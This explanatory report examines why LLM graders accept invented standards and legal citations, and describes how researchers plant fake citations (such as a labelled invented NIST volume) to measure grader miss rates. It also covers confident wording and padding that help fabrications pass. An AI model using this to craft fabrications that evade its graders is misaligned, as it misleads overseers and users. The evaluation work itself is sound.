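# Why automated graders accept invented standards and regulations

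## What does a grader do with an answer that cites an invented standard?

A grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores or checks another model's answers. The research literature usually calls it an "LLM judge". Companies and researchers use graders because human experts are expensive and slow, while older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and so miss much of what makes an answer right or wrong. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents graders as a way to mark answers at machine scale while reading them more as an expert would.

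Many of the answers that graders mark rely on a citation to a technical standard, a regulation or a regulator's circular, and language models sometimes invent one. A grader may still give a high mark for factual accuracy to an answer with a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a document that its supposed issuer never published. No published study appears to treat invented standards as a separate class of grading error. The closest measurements come from law. Statutes are a fairly good stand-in for standards because they also have issuers, numbers and sections, while court cases are a looser one.

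### What goes in and what comes out

Gu and colleagues write the grading process as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the material to grade, $C$ is the context that the developer puts around it, $\oplus$ joins them into one prompt, $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model generating text from that prompt, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting evaluation. In a question-and-answer test the prompt normally holds the question, the answer and a rubric, meaning a list of criteria for the marks. Some developers add a correct answer or a set of source documents. Whatever the grader uses to check a citation has to come from that prompt or from what the model retained from its training, unless the developer also attaches a search tool.

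The evaluation can be a number (1 to 5, 1 to 10, or 0 to 100), a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a pick from several options. One widely used prompt that Gu and colleagues quote asks for one overall score from 1 to 10, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Another scheme has the grader rate accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness from 1 to 3 each, then give an overall score from 1 to 5. In both cases, the model generates its assessment of factual accuracy as text after reading the prompt, with no separate fact-checking step unless someone builds one. The 1-to-10 prompt does not tell the grader to check that a cited document exists.

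Graders often write a justification beside the score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces several justifications for scores on Thai bar-exam essays. Claude 4.6 Opus gave one essay 5.5 and explained that the candidate had invoked Section 1023 but left out Section 1023/1, the exception that decided the case. Two other graders gave the essay 5.5 and 6, and the human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. So a grader can catch an error involving a single section number, at least when the error is an omission. Recognizing that a cited section does not exist is a different task.

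### Reference-free, reference-based and source-fed grading

In reference-free grading, the grader is given the question and the answer, but no reference answer or source. The 1-to-10 prompt works this way unless the developer adds one of these. This method is cheap, and it is the only option when nobody has written a correct answer.

Reference-based grading adds a correct answer for comparison, which helps with grading the substance but can distort how citations are graded. *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 study of question answering over Korean statutes, found 88.30% agreement between its grader and human evaluators. Where they disagreed, the grader tended to mark down responses that gave more specific detail than a short official answer, because it treated that answer as the gold standard. It also passed some generic answers that human evaluators penalised for lacking a necessary name, such as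 the responsible ministry. If the reference answer gives a rule without its source, a grader that marks down extra detail would penalise genuine and invented standard numbers alike.

Source-fed grading gives the grader the documents that the answer should rest on. In a simple version, the grader receives an article and a sentence and judges whether the article supports the sentence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examines a more elaborate version, in which the grader receives an amendment record listing which document replaced which and when each replacement took effect. How much this helps depends heavily on what the supplied material leaves out.

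In all three set-ups, a low mark alone is weak evidence that the grader found the bad citation, because it may have lowered the mark for another reason, such as length. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* notes that most evaluations of graders report whether the grader flagged an answer but not why. The paper itself counts a fault involving a replaced document as caught only if the grader's output states that the document was replaced. Under the equivalent rule for invented standards, the output must state that the citation does not exist or cannot be verified.

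### Why the identifier is easy to imitate

A standard's identifier is a short code in a regular format. For example, ISO's *Quality management systems. Requirements* (2015) has the code ISO 9001:2015, which gives the issuer (the International Organization for Standardization), the number, and the year of the edition. An answer may add a clause number. Identifiers for regulators' circulars tend to follow the same format, with an issuing body, a serial number, a year and a paragraph.

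The issuer is the easiest part of a citation to copy, because there are few well-known standards bodies and their acronyms appear often in training text.

The internet's technical documents, called RFCs (short for "Request for Comments"), are numbered sequentially, but some numbers were never issued. The RFC Editor's index goes from RFC 13 straight to RFC 15. IETF's *Example RFC Numbers* (2023), a draft proposal to set aside some unused numbers for use in examples, lists 14, 159 and 1839 as available. The only way to find out that a number such as 1839 was never issued is to check the index, which marks such numbers "Not Issued".

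The year in a citation doesn't show whether a standard is real either. ISO's catalogue list for tea includes ISO 3720:1981 and ISO 3720:1986, both withdrawn editions of the black tea standard. "ISO 3720:1983" looks just as plausible but isn't in the list. A harder case is ISO/CD 22170, a committee draft on masala chai that is in the list even though ISO deleted it before publication. If an answer cites "ISO 22170" as the standard for masala chai, a search for the number returns a hit, even though ISO never published that standard.

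Clause numbers are the hardest part to check. A catalogue entry typically gives a title, a date and a status, so the checker needs the standard's text to see whether clause 7.4 exists.

### A running example

Take a question about the minimum length for a password that is a service's only login check, and this answer:

> Under NIST SP 800-63D-4, Section 3.2, a password used as the only authentication factor must have at least 15 characters.

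SP 800-63 is a real suite of guidelines on digital identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The rule is also real, since NIST requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone and at least eight for one used with other factors. The document number was invented for this example.

Checking the citation to SP 800-63D-4 takes a minute. The rule belongs to SP 800-63B-4, the authentication volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). Its catalogue entry lists the other parts of the suite as SP 800-63-4, SP 800-63A-4 and SP 800-63C-4, with no volume D. The slides of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* (2025) cover the same four volumes, and the previous edition of the guidelines also stopped at C. Going by NIST's own list, SP 800-63D-4 is therefore a fabricated citation, though that label would need revisiting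 if NIST published a volume D.

Replacing the invented reference with "SP 800-63B-4" and its proper section makes the whole answer correct. The example is therefore a fairly clean test, because only the citation is wrong and a grader that checks only the 15-character rule will miss the error.

### Four ways for a citation to be wrong

Small changes to the example produce four different faults, and each takes different information to detect.

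| Fault | Citation given for the 15-character rule | What is wrong | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent document | SP 800-63D-4 | NIST has published no such volume | The issuer's list of publications |
| Invented clause | SP 800-63B-4, Section 3.1.1.9 | The volume is real, the section is not | The document's text or table of contents |
| Misattributed citation | SP 800-63A-4 | The volume is real but covers identity proofing and enrollment | The document's text |
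| Superseded citation | SP 800-63B, 2020 edition | SP 800-63B-4 replaced it in July 2025 | The document's status on the date in question |

The misattributed version is perhaps the most natural mistake, because SP 800-63A-4 (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) belongs to the same suite and has the same main title. The citation would pass a check that the document exists.

A citation can also have two of these faults at once. According to Enzoic, a security vendor, the earlier guidance set the minimum at eight characters, so an answer that cites the 2020 edition for a 15-character rule both relies on a superseded document and misattributes the rule. Citing that edition for eight characters reports an old rule accurately. A correct answer can also become outdated. LRQA's *ISO 9001 revision update* gave 16 September 2026 as the expected publication date of a new edition of the quality-management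 standard, and ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* announces that this edition replaces ISO 9001:2015. An answer that names the 2015 edition as the latest could be right in August 2026 and wrong in October.

Legal researchers make similar distinctions. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, list eight ways in which a legal claim can lack proper authority, among them a source that does not exist, a real source that does not support the claim, and a rule that is obsolete. They also point out that existence is a matter of degree, since a real document can be cited for a provision or quotation it does not contain. They consider an invented case the simplest failure and think existing citation checks already handle it well. That seems right for a checker with a list of real cases, but it does not apply to a grader that has only the question and the answer.

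*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used a grader to sort 5,140 numbered citations from 15 models. The grader classed 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real norms that did not support the claim, and 1.6%, or about 80 citations, as non-existent. Weak models cited non-existent norms more often, with a rate of up to 5.8% for Nova Lite. A three-person legal team agreed with the grader's "wrong-or-invented" flag in 91% of cases. The grader never flagged a citation that the lawyers accepted, so the remaining 9% would be faults that the lawyers found and the grader missed. Because the flag combines wrong and invented citations, the 91% does not measure how well the grader detects invented ones alone, and the 1.6% could be too low.

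Even a low rate can matter. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that since late 2022, courts have sanctioned lawyers and self-represented litigants for filings that cite authorities that do not exist or do not support the point.

### Fabricated confidence

The running example states its invented number flatly, as if anyone could open the document. Fabricated confidence means stating an invented fact or citation without any hedge, as though it were established. The phrase has no settled technical definition. Taranukhin and Shwartz use a related term, "epistemic overreach", for when a system gives confident advice although authority is missing or conflicting, or the facts are unknown. Their term is broader because it also covers overconfident use of real sources.

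An answer that says "NIST may have a volume on this, possibly SP 800-63D-4, but check the number" contains a citation just as fabricated as the one in the flat version, but it doesn't express false confidence, and it warns the reader.

Fabricated confidence differs from a model's stated probability of being right. If a model attaches "90% sure" to its answers, an evaluator can collect many such answers and check whether about nine in ten are correct. An evaluator can identify fabricated confidence from a single sentence, even one without a number, if they know that the cited document does not exist. The term describes the wording on the page and implies nothing about what the model internally "believes".

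The harm falls mainly on readers who cannot check. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on a Polish qualifying exam in public-procurement law. It found non-existent statutes and valid provisions applied to irrelevant points, though not pervasive factual fabrication, and warned that such texts can give non-experts a "false sense of legal correctness". Whether the same flat tone also raises a grader's score is a separate empirical question.

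### What a reference-free grader would need to know

Suppose a grader receives the password question, the answer citing SP 800-63D-4, and an instruction to rate accuracy from 1 to 10. The most direct way to reject the citation is to know that the suite contains only a base volume and volumes A, B and C. Knowing that 63A-4, 63B-4 and 63C-4 exist, or even knowing them well, does not rule out a D. The grader's knowledge of the full list must also be current on the day of grading. NIST released the final suite in July 2025, so a model whose training data ends earlier could know at most the drafts and the previous suite. The previous suite had no D either, which is a reason for suspicion, but an issuer might add a volume in a new revision.

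The grader could instead know that the 15-character rule is in SP 800-63B-4 and object that the answer names the wrong volume. This objection is useful and might lower the score, but it treats SP 800-63D-4 as a real document with different contents. The grader catches the invented volume only if it adds that it knows of no such volume.

Knowledge of the password rule alone probably makes the invented standard harder to detect. A grader with the correct 15-character minimum will find the substance of the answer correct, which is an obvious reason to score it highly. A grader with only the old eight-character minimum might mark the answer down, but it would also mark down the version that cites the real document.

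A grader without this knowledge can still report that it cannot verify SP 800-63D-4, which is invented, and that counts as a catch. But if it also reports that it cannot verify SP 800-63B-4, which is real, its reports don't help the user tell the two apart.

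## What do invented citations look like, and how are they planted in test answers?

A test of whether graders catch invented citations needs fakes that resemble the ones models write. Two sources from July 2026 show roughly what those look like: a benchmark of questions about data-protection law and an Indian court case about a tribunal's order. Neither covers technical standards, though the benchmark comes closer.

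### What models write when they don't know the article

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely accessible models which article of a law governs a given matter. The laws were the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has 99 articles, and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), which has 43. Each law had 60 questions, in both Arabic and English. Of these, 24 asked directly for an article, and 18 asked whether a named article covers a given matter, with half naming the wrong article. The remaining 18 were traps with no correct article. For example, one asked which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, but that deadline is in the implementing regulations. The prompt always offered "no such article" and "unsure" as options, so no model had to guess.

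Limits on free accounts cut the collection to 372 of the 720 planned responses, including only 55 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the direct questions, the models named the right GDPR article 94–100% of the time, but the right Saudi article only about 7–40% of the time. The language of the question made little difference. Of the 90 fabrications, 82 concerned the Saudi law.

Alrajeh's "fabrication" category includes citations to documents or articles that don't exist (such as Article 57 of the PDPL, a number beyond the end of the law), citations to the wrong real article, and substantive claims about Article 32 of the PDPL, which a later decree repealed. The paper gives only the combined total of 90. Judging by its error analysis, most were probably citations to the wrong real article, as in the Colombian benchmark.

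On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the models' wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one, and being off by one was the most common error. Some wrong citations recurred, with Article 13 appearing twelve times and Article 7 ten times. Alrajeh checked whether the models were borrowing numbers from the GDPR, for example by placing a right to data portability in "Article 20" of the Saudi law, and found no case of this in 15 responses. So a realistic fake should use the issuer's own numbering and be close to a real entry. "Article 57" is an easier test, because anyone who knows that the Saudi law ends at Article 43 can reject it.

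The models' mean stated confidence was 0.91 on fabricated citations and 0.95 on correct answers, and 91% of the fabrications had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. A cut-off on stated confidence would therefore either let most fabrications through or reject most correct answers. But stated confidence is only indirect evidence about confident wording.

Some of the more striking results come from very few responses. The traps about deadlines in the implementing regulations had the highest fabrication rate, 67%, but that figure is based on only nine responses. Two of the four responses about the repealed article contained invented content. Only one researcher verified the answer key.

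### Six citations in an Indian insolvency order

The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) shows several kinds of fabrication in one document. In August 2024 the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai admitted an insolvency application against Essel Infraprojects and cited six supposed precedents. The appellate tribunal listed all six in its own judgment and upheld the order in September 2025. The Supreme Court examined the citations itself and set both decisions aside on 2 July 2026.

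Three of the six citations don't exist. One was "(2019) 16 SCC 528", which has the usual form of a year, a volume, a law report and a page. Two others were real cases with correct citations, but the paragraphs the tribunal quoted aren't in them. In the sixth, the tribunal cited *State Bank of India v. M/s Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure Ltd* as 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341, which is the citation of a case with a different name, *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*, and added a paragraph that doesn't exist.

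A checker that only looked up the citations would have found a document for three of the six. If it had also compared the case names, it would have caught the sixth citation, but catching the other two would have required reading the judgments. Aggarwal, Desikan and Patel suggest in *Non-existent citations, real consequences* that courts require a standardised list of citations with every filing, so that a simple program can check the cases and quoted extracts against a database.

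They also point out that neither side's lawyers nor the appellate tribunal detected the fakes before the second appeal, but this evidence is weakened because it is unclear how hard anyone looked. According to Business Standard's *SC says fake citations issue in Essel insolvency case under review*, the appellate tribunal merely recorded the six authorities and based its decision on a clause in the guarantee deed. The origin of the fakes is also unclear. The Supreme Court treated them as AI-generated, and the bank said they came from the tribunal's own research, but the Indian news site The Wire notes that the judgment identifies no AI tool, user or prompt.

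The Supreme Court of India also describes an English case closer to an invented regulation. A law firm's AI program fabricated a quotation from a statute, a junior associate at the firm accepted it, and the supervising partners didn't notice.

### Writing the fake

Real cases like these are a poor basis for measuring graders, because someone has to discover each fabrication first, and the ones that nobody discovers are missing from the count. Researchers get around this by planting errors, which means inserting a known fault into an answer and seeing whether the grader finds it. There doesn't seem to be a published procedure for planting invented standards, but tests that plant other errors supply most of the parts. With the password example, the steps would be:

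1. Choose an answer whose substance and citation an expert has confirmed, here the 15-character rule with SP 800-63B-4 as its source.
2. Write a false identifier in the issuer's own format, such as SP 800-63D-4.
3. Check the issuer's list of publications to confirm that the document doesn't exist, and record the date.
4. Replace the identifier wherever it appears and leave every other word alone.
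5. Keep the original answer as the matched control, meaning the same answer with the real and correct citation.
6. Have people read both versions before a grader sees either.

Invented citations are better without clause numbers. If a test answer cites the invented "SP 800-63D-4, Section 3.2", its control must cite the correct section of the real volume, so the two answers may differ in both the volume and the section number.

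The second step can follow *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025), in which an interviewer model questions another model over five turns about a textbook concept such as natural selection. The interviewer asks for the main idea, an example and a verifiable detail, then in the fourth turn introduces something fictional as though it were established. In the last turn, it tests how far the other model will elaborate on the fiction. The fictions come from three pools: experts who don't exist, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance"; templates for false claims, such as one that credits an idea to the "1887 Copenhagen Accords"; and technical-sounding phrases, such as "the Mercer-Higgins exception" in ethics. The accords are the closest to an invented standard because they are a dated document that a reader could try to look up. The sample prompt for the fictional expert specifies academic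 language, a question under 50 words, and no hint that the expert is fictional.

Baxi's test puts the fiction in a question to the model, and Baxi acknowledges that the model may play along to be cooperative, not because it believes the fiction. This should matter less for a grader, which is told to look for errors. Baxi also did not calibrate how hard the fictions were to spot, so the average result depends partly on the mix of easy and hard ones.

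*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) plants misattributed citations, rather than invented ones, in legal briefs. It keeps the case citation but has a model rewrite what the court held, for instance by reversing who bears the burden of proof or removing a limit on the ruling. A test of graders should count these misattributions separately from invented documents.

Researchers can also vary how bad the planted fault is. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had models damage correct texts at six levels, from 0 (a paraphrase) to 5 (severe hallucination), and used the level in place of a human quality rating. They were testing automatic metrics such as BLEU. For each metric they computed how closely its scores followed the damage levels and, separately, how closely they followed human ratings. They then calculated

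$$MC = \rho(\mathbf{r}_h, \mathbf{r}_s)$$

where $\mathbf{r}_h$ lists the metrics' correlations with human ratings, $\mathbf{r}_s$ lists their correlations with the damage levels, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A value near 1 means that the artificial damage ranks the metrics much as people would. It exceeded 0.9 in several set-ups for Czech and Slovak question answering, but stayed between about 0.28 and 0.49 for translation from English to Czech. Planted damage can therefore stand in for human ratings on some tasks, but this needs checking for each new one.

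Level 0 is worth copying in a citation test, because a reworded but undamaged answer shows whether the grader reacts to the rewording itself. The rest of the scale needs changing, because severe damage is usually easier to notice and the hardest fake standard to notice is probably the one with a number closest to a real one. A citation test could grade its fakes by how close their numbers are to real ones, from a badly formed number to one right next to a real document's.

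### Confirming that the document does not exist

Baxi read each invented item and searched Google Scholar to confirm that it did not exist. This check is reasonable for a made-up professor but weak for a regulator's circular, because Google Scholar mainly covers academic work and may not list real circulars either. The issuer's own list is much better evidence, if it is complete.

The automatic verification step in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) agreed with blind human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish a citation that doesn't exist from one that its databases don't cover. A language model with web search therefore re-examined all 31,980 citations that the first step had marked as fabricated or unverifiable. The study accepted the citations marked as real without review, which also proved unreliable. So the real citations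 in the matched controls need checking as carefully as the fakes.

The same study counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real with a metadata error, but counts a real title cited with another work's authors as fabricated. By that rule, "ISO 3720:1983", the black tea standard with a made-up year, would be a real standard with a wrong date. It would make a poor test item because people could reasonably disagree about whether a grader that accepts it has accepted an invented document.

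An answer key produced by a model can also fail. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* included a second set of documents on Indian rooftop-solar regulation, with an amendment record that an AI pipeline extracted. The answer key for that set failed the paper's quality checks, and the main results don't use it.

### Changing nothing else

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) describes a procedure for isolating one error in answers that models write from supplied passages. A model altered one fact throughout the passages for a question, such as changing a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. Three models then wrote answers from the altered passages, and the same three models graded every answer against the original passages without being told what had changed.

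Each alteration had to pass five checks, which the paper calls gates, and 275 of the 300 passed them all. The right-hand column below adapts the gates to an invented standard.

| Gate | What Selvam and Ghosh require | Equivalent for an invented standard |
|---|---|---|
| Type validity | The new value fits the grammar and is the same kind of thing | The fake number follows the issuer's format |
| Answer causality | A faithful answer would change with the new value | The answer relies on the citation and doesn't just mention it in passing |
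| Global consistency | Every rewritten passage supports the new claim | Every mention of the document has the fake number |
| No leakage | The old value and anything that reveals it are gone | No title, link or footnote still points to the real document |
| Contradiction | The original passages contradict the new claim | The issuer lists the real document and not the fake one |

One alteration changed "two" to "seventeen" in a passage about upgrades to the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In the altered passage, seventeen of the network's 19 upgrades caused notable price changes. The alteration failed on type validity, answer causality and leakage.

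Altering the sources produces natural-sounding answers, but many don't contain the planted error. Depending on the model, only 47–51% of the answers adopted the false value. Others refused, gave both values or avoided the point. Editing the finished answer, as in the six steps above, guarantees that it contains the error, but the text may not be quite what a model would have written.

Selvam and Ghosh also show why the reason for a grader's objection matters. Their graders flagged some answers that had avoided the planted error, which looked like false alarms. A human reviewer checked 25 of these and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the grader had found another real error, two were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. One answer linked ASC 842, a real accounting standard, to recent changes by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the source attributed the standard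 to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, so the grader was right to object. In a test of invented citations, a valid objection like this to a control would mean the control was faulty.

### A set of planted answers in which none was valid

Skipping the human check can waste a lot of effort, as Ballı (2026) found in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*. Ballı asked graders to pick the factual answer from pairs in which a model had deliberately written the other answer to be false. One grader, GLM, chose correctly about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap held when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and Ballı developed an explanation based on how little Turkish GLM had probably seen in training. When a different model wrote the false answers, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, which seemed to show an interaction between the grader and the model that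 wrote the answers.

Ballı then read the answers and found that none of the supposedly false ones was valid. Of these, 81% were conversational openings such as "Of course" that broke off after a few letters, 12.2% copied the factual answer exactly, and the rest were other fragments. The cause was a setting meant for the graders' one-letter verdicts, which had also limited the generated answers to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With a limit of 300 tokens, 98.8% of the false answers were valid and GLM chose correctly every time. The entire gap between the languages came from the broken items, and none of the statistical checks had revealed this.

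Ballı describes this as a test oracle problem. In software engineering, a test oracle is a way of deciding mechanically whether an output is correct. No such oracle exists for a false answer that a model writes freely, because someone has to read the answer to judge its quality. A false answer that a fixed rule derives from a correct one is easier to check. Ballı applied a rule that changes the first number in a sentence to 50 Turkish sentences, but deliberately skipped the change at random, leaving 20 unaltered. A plain comparison of the two texts flagged all 20 and none of the other 30.

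Invented standards suit this approach well. If one script replaces "63B" with "63D", another can confirm that only one identifier changed, and a lookup in the issuer's list can confirm that the new one isn't listed. Both checks are needed because the text comparison alone would pass a swap from one real document to another.

For answers that a model has written, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before computing anything. The number comes from the chance of seeing at least one faulty item. If a share $p$ of the items is faulty, a reader who wants to see one with probability $C$ needs

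$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

items. For 99% certainty that is 13 items when 30% are faulty, 21 when 20% are, and 44 when 10% are. So this amount of reading will expose a badly broken set, but it can easily miss a fault that affects one item in twenty. A fake standard that turns out to be real is likely to be that kind of rare fault, so it makes sense to look up every planted number instead of a sample.

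### Crossing the citation with the tone

The six steps produce two versions of each answer, which is enough to measure whether a grader notices an invented citation. We need four versions to test whether confident wording makes the grader more likely to accept it. All four below begin with the same sentence: "A password used as the only authentication factor must have at least 15 characters."

| | Real citation | Invented citation |
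|---|---|---|
| Confident | "The source is NIST SP 800-63B-4." | "The source is NIST SP 800-63D-4." |
| Hedged | "The source may be NIST SP 800-63B-4, but check the number." | "The source may be NIST SP 800-63D-4, but check the number." |

The hedge applies only to the citation, because hedging the 15-character rule would change the substance of the answer. Its wording should be the same in both hedged versions. The grader should see each version in a separate session, because seeing them side by side would reveal which part the researcher changed.

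Let $s_{RC}$, $s_{IC}$, $s_{RH}$ and $s_{IH}$ be the average scores, with R and I for a real or invented citation and C and H for confident or hedged wording. The useful quantity is

$$(s_{RC} - s_{IC}) - (s_{RH} - s_{IH})$$

which is the penalty for inventing a citation under confident wording, minus the same penalty under hedged wording. Suppose the four averages are 8.5, 8.0, 8.0 and 6.5. The invented citation then costs 0.5 points when the wording is confident and 1.5 points when it is hedged, so the difference is −1.0 and confident wording protects the fake. If confidence raised the scores of real and invented citations equally, the difference would be zero. The grader would still be rewarding tone, but the tone wouldn't be hiding fabrications in particular.

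A good grader would, if anything, score an answer that states an invented citation confidently below one that hedges the same citation, because the hedge at least warns the reader. The hedge also makes the answer slightly longer, so a researcher who finds a difference in scores should check that length doesn't fully explain it.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy

The catch rate is the share of planted answers in which the grader flags the planted citation as non-existent or unverifiable. The false-alarm rate is the share of matched controls in which the grader flags a real and correct citation as wrong or invented.

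If a remark such as "I cannot verify this document" counts as a catch on a planted answer, it must also count as a false alarm on a control.

Balanced accuracy combines the two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{catch rate} + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}{2}$$

A grader that flags everything catches every fake but gets every control wrong, so it scores 0.5. A grader that flags nothing also scores 0.5, and one that flags at random scores 0.5 on average. Similarly, a grader that flags every older citation would look like a good detector if it were tested only on answers that cite replaced documents, so *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* includes three further answers for each of those.

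For example, two graders might each check 100 planted answers and their 100 matched controls. Grader A flags 70 of the planted answers and 40 of the controls. Grader B flags 45 of the planted answers and 5 of the controls.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.70 | 0.40 | (0.70 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.65 |
| Grader B | 0.45 | 0.05 | (0.45 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.70 |

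Grader A catches more fakes, but grader B is better at telling fakes from real citations. Users want a grader that flags the fake citation in a matched pair but not the real one. The totals show that B did this in 40 to 45 of the 100 pairs, but for A they allow anything from 30 to 60. Researchers should therefore report the number of pairs each grader gets right as well as the two rates.

With samples of this size, the 0.05 gap between the graders could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13 if the two graders' results are treated as independent. A pair-by-pair analysis might narrow the interval, but distinguishing graders this similar probably requires several hundred pairs.

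Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to the two rates, which may not suit the user. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers with an invented citation, $m$ the cost of missing one, and $f$ the cost of a false alarm. A misses 30% of fakes and B misses 55%, while A raises false alarms on 40% of real citations and B on 5%. A is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$0.25\,\pi m > 0.35\,(1-\pi) f$$

If half of all answers contain a fake, as in the test, A is the better choice when a miss is at least 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If 2% do, a miss has to be about 69 times as bad. That could be true of a safety standard for a pressure vessel, where a missed fake might lead to an injury and a false alarm takes a few minutes of looking up a number.

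## How often do graders miss planted fabrications?

Published miss rates range from about 3% to 97%, mostly because the studies planted different errors and gave their graders different material to check them against. None of these studies planted invented standards, but the closest planted made-up facts, including some made-up references.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2024) introduced FBI, a benchmark of 2,400 examples in 22 categories, made by damaging good answers in targeted ways. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026), graders missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average. Graders with a correct answer to compare against did better than graders that scored a single answer or chose between two. The average covers four abilities, only one of which is factual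 accuracy, so it isn't a miss rate for factual errors. It also comes from models from 2024 or earlier.

### Fabrications compared with other planted errors

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a flawed counterpart to the correct answer for each of 2,092 questions on medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Each flawed answer contained one planted error. In 523 of them, the error was a fabrication, meaning a plausible but unsupported claim, such as a made-up entity, mechanism, statistic or reference. The rest were split equally among logical reversals (for example, swapping cause and effect), overclaims (removing a hedge) and omissions (dropping an essential condition or exception).

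Seven graders read each question with both answers and chose the better one. They had no sources. Their instructions were to choose the more accurate, complete and reliable answer, with no mention of fabrication. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a grader that always picked the first answer would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Grader | Fabrication | Logical reversal | Overclaim | Omission |
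|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 | 93 | 97 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 95 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 88 | 94 | 95 |

On average, the seven graders preferred the flawed answer in 14% of the fabrication pairs, 7% of the omission pairs, 4% of the reversal pairs and 3% of the overclaim pairs. Fabrications were the hardest type overall, although the two Claude models missed omissions more often. Results also varied much more between graders for fabrications than for any other type.

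These figures probably understate how many fabrications went unnoticed. A grader that sees no difference between two answers still has to choose one, and a random guess is right half the time. If graders guessed at random whenever they noticed nothing, the share of unnoticed fabrications would be twice the share of wrong choices, or about 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 40% for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-4o-mini. This conversion is rough because graders' preferences about order and length make their guesses not quite random.

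A grader can also choose correctly without noticing the planted error, so Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 100 explanations from each grader, all from pairs where the choice was correct. It judged that 622 of the 700 explanations (89%) identified the error. A comparison with a human annotator suggests that it was slightly too strict, so the true share may be a little higher. The figure combines all four error types.

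Li and colleagues don't separate the fabricated references from the fabricated mechanisms, entities and statistics. This matters because general knowledge of the subject could help a grader reject a made-up mechanism, but it helps much less with a made-up document number.

### Harder fabrications

The high scores in the table depend heavily on who wrote the fabrications. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the questions, 50 per error type, using the same instructions. GPT-4o rated the new errors about as subtle as the original ones (3.88 versus 3.82 out of 5), but every grader did worse on them. The drop was largest for fabrications, ranging from 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 40 points for Llama-3.3-70B.

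Li and colleagues report the drops but not the starting scores. If the graders began at roughly the levels in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be about 75% correct on the new fabrications, the two Gemini models and Claude Haiku 4.5 a little over 60%, and the other three below 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also judging fabrications it had written itself, which might have helped it. With 50 pairs per type, none of these estimates is precise, but all seven graders' scores fell.

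In a second, separate set of difficult pairs, some graders chose the fabricated answer more often than the correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had given the correct answer in each pair a minor flaw and added one or two true statements to the flawed answer, leaving the planted error in place. On the 39 fabrication pairs in this set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 81% of the time, GPT-4o 42% and GPT-4o-mini 27%. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini is 15% to 38%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for its result. The interval for GPT-4o includes 50%, so chance could explain its result.

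These pairs resemble the problem of invented standards more closely than the original pairs do. In the password example, everything around "SP 800-63D-4" is true, and a helpful answer would probably add more true advice about passwords. If true statements can outweigh a fabrication in a grader's overall judgment, an otherwise good answer that cites an invented source is hard to grade correctly.

Length had a similar effect on some graders. GPT-4o padded the flawed answers to about twice their length without changing the error. As a grader, it chose correctly both before and after the padding in only 62% of pairs across all four error types, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

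When the correct answer was shown first, at least one of the seven graders chose wrongly on 152 of the 523 fabrications (29%), but on only 16 of the 523 logical reversals (3%). The rate was about 7% for both overclaims and omissions. A user who ran all seven graders and investigated every disagreement would therefore investigate more fabrications than all the other types combined.

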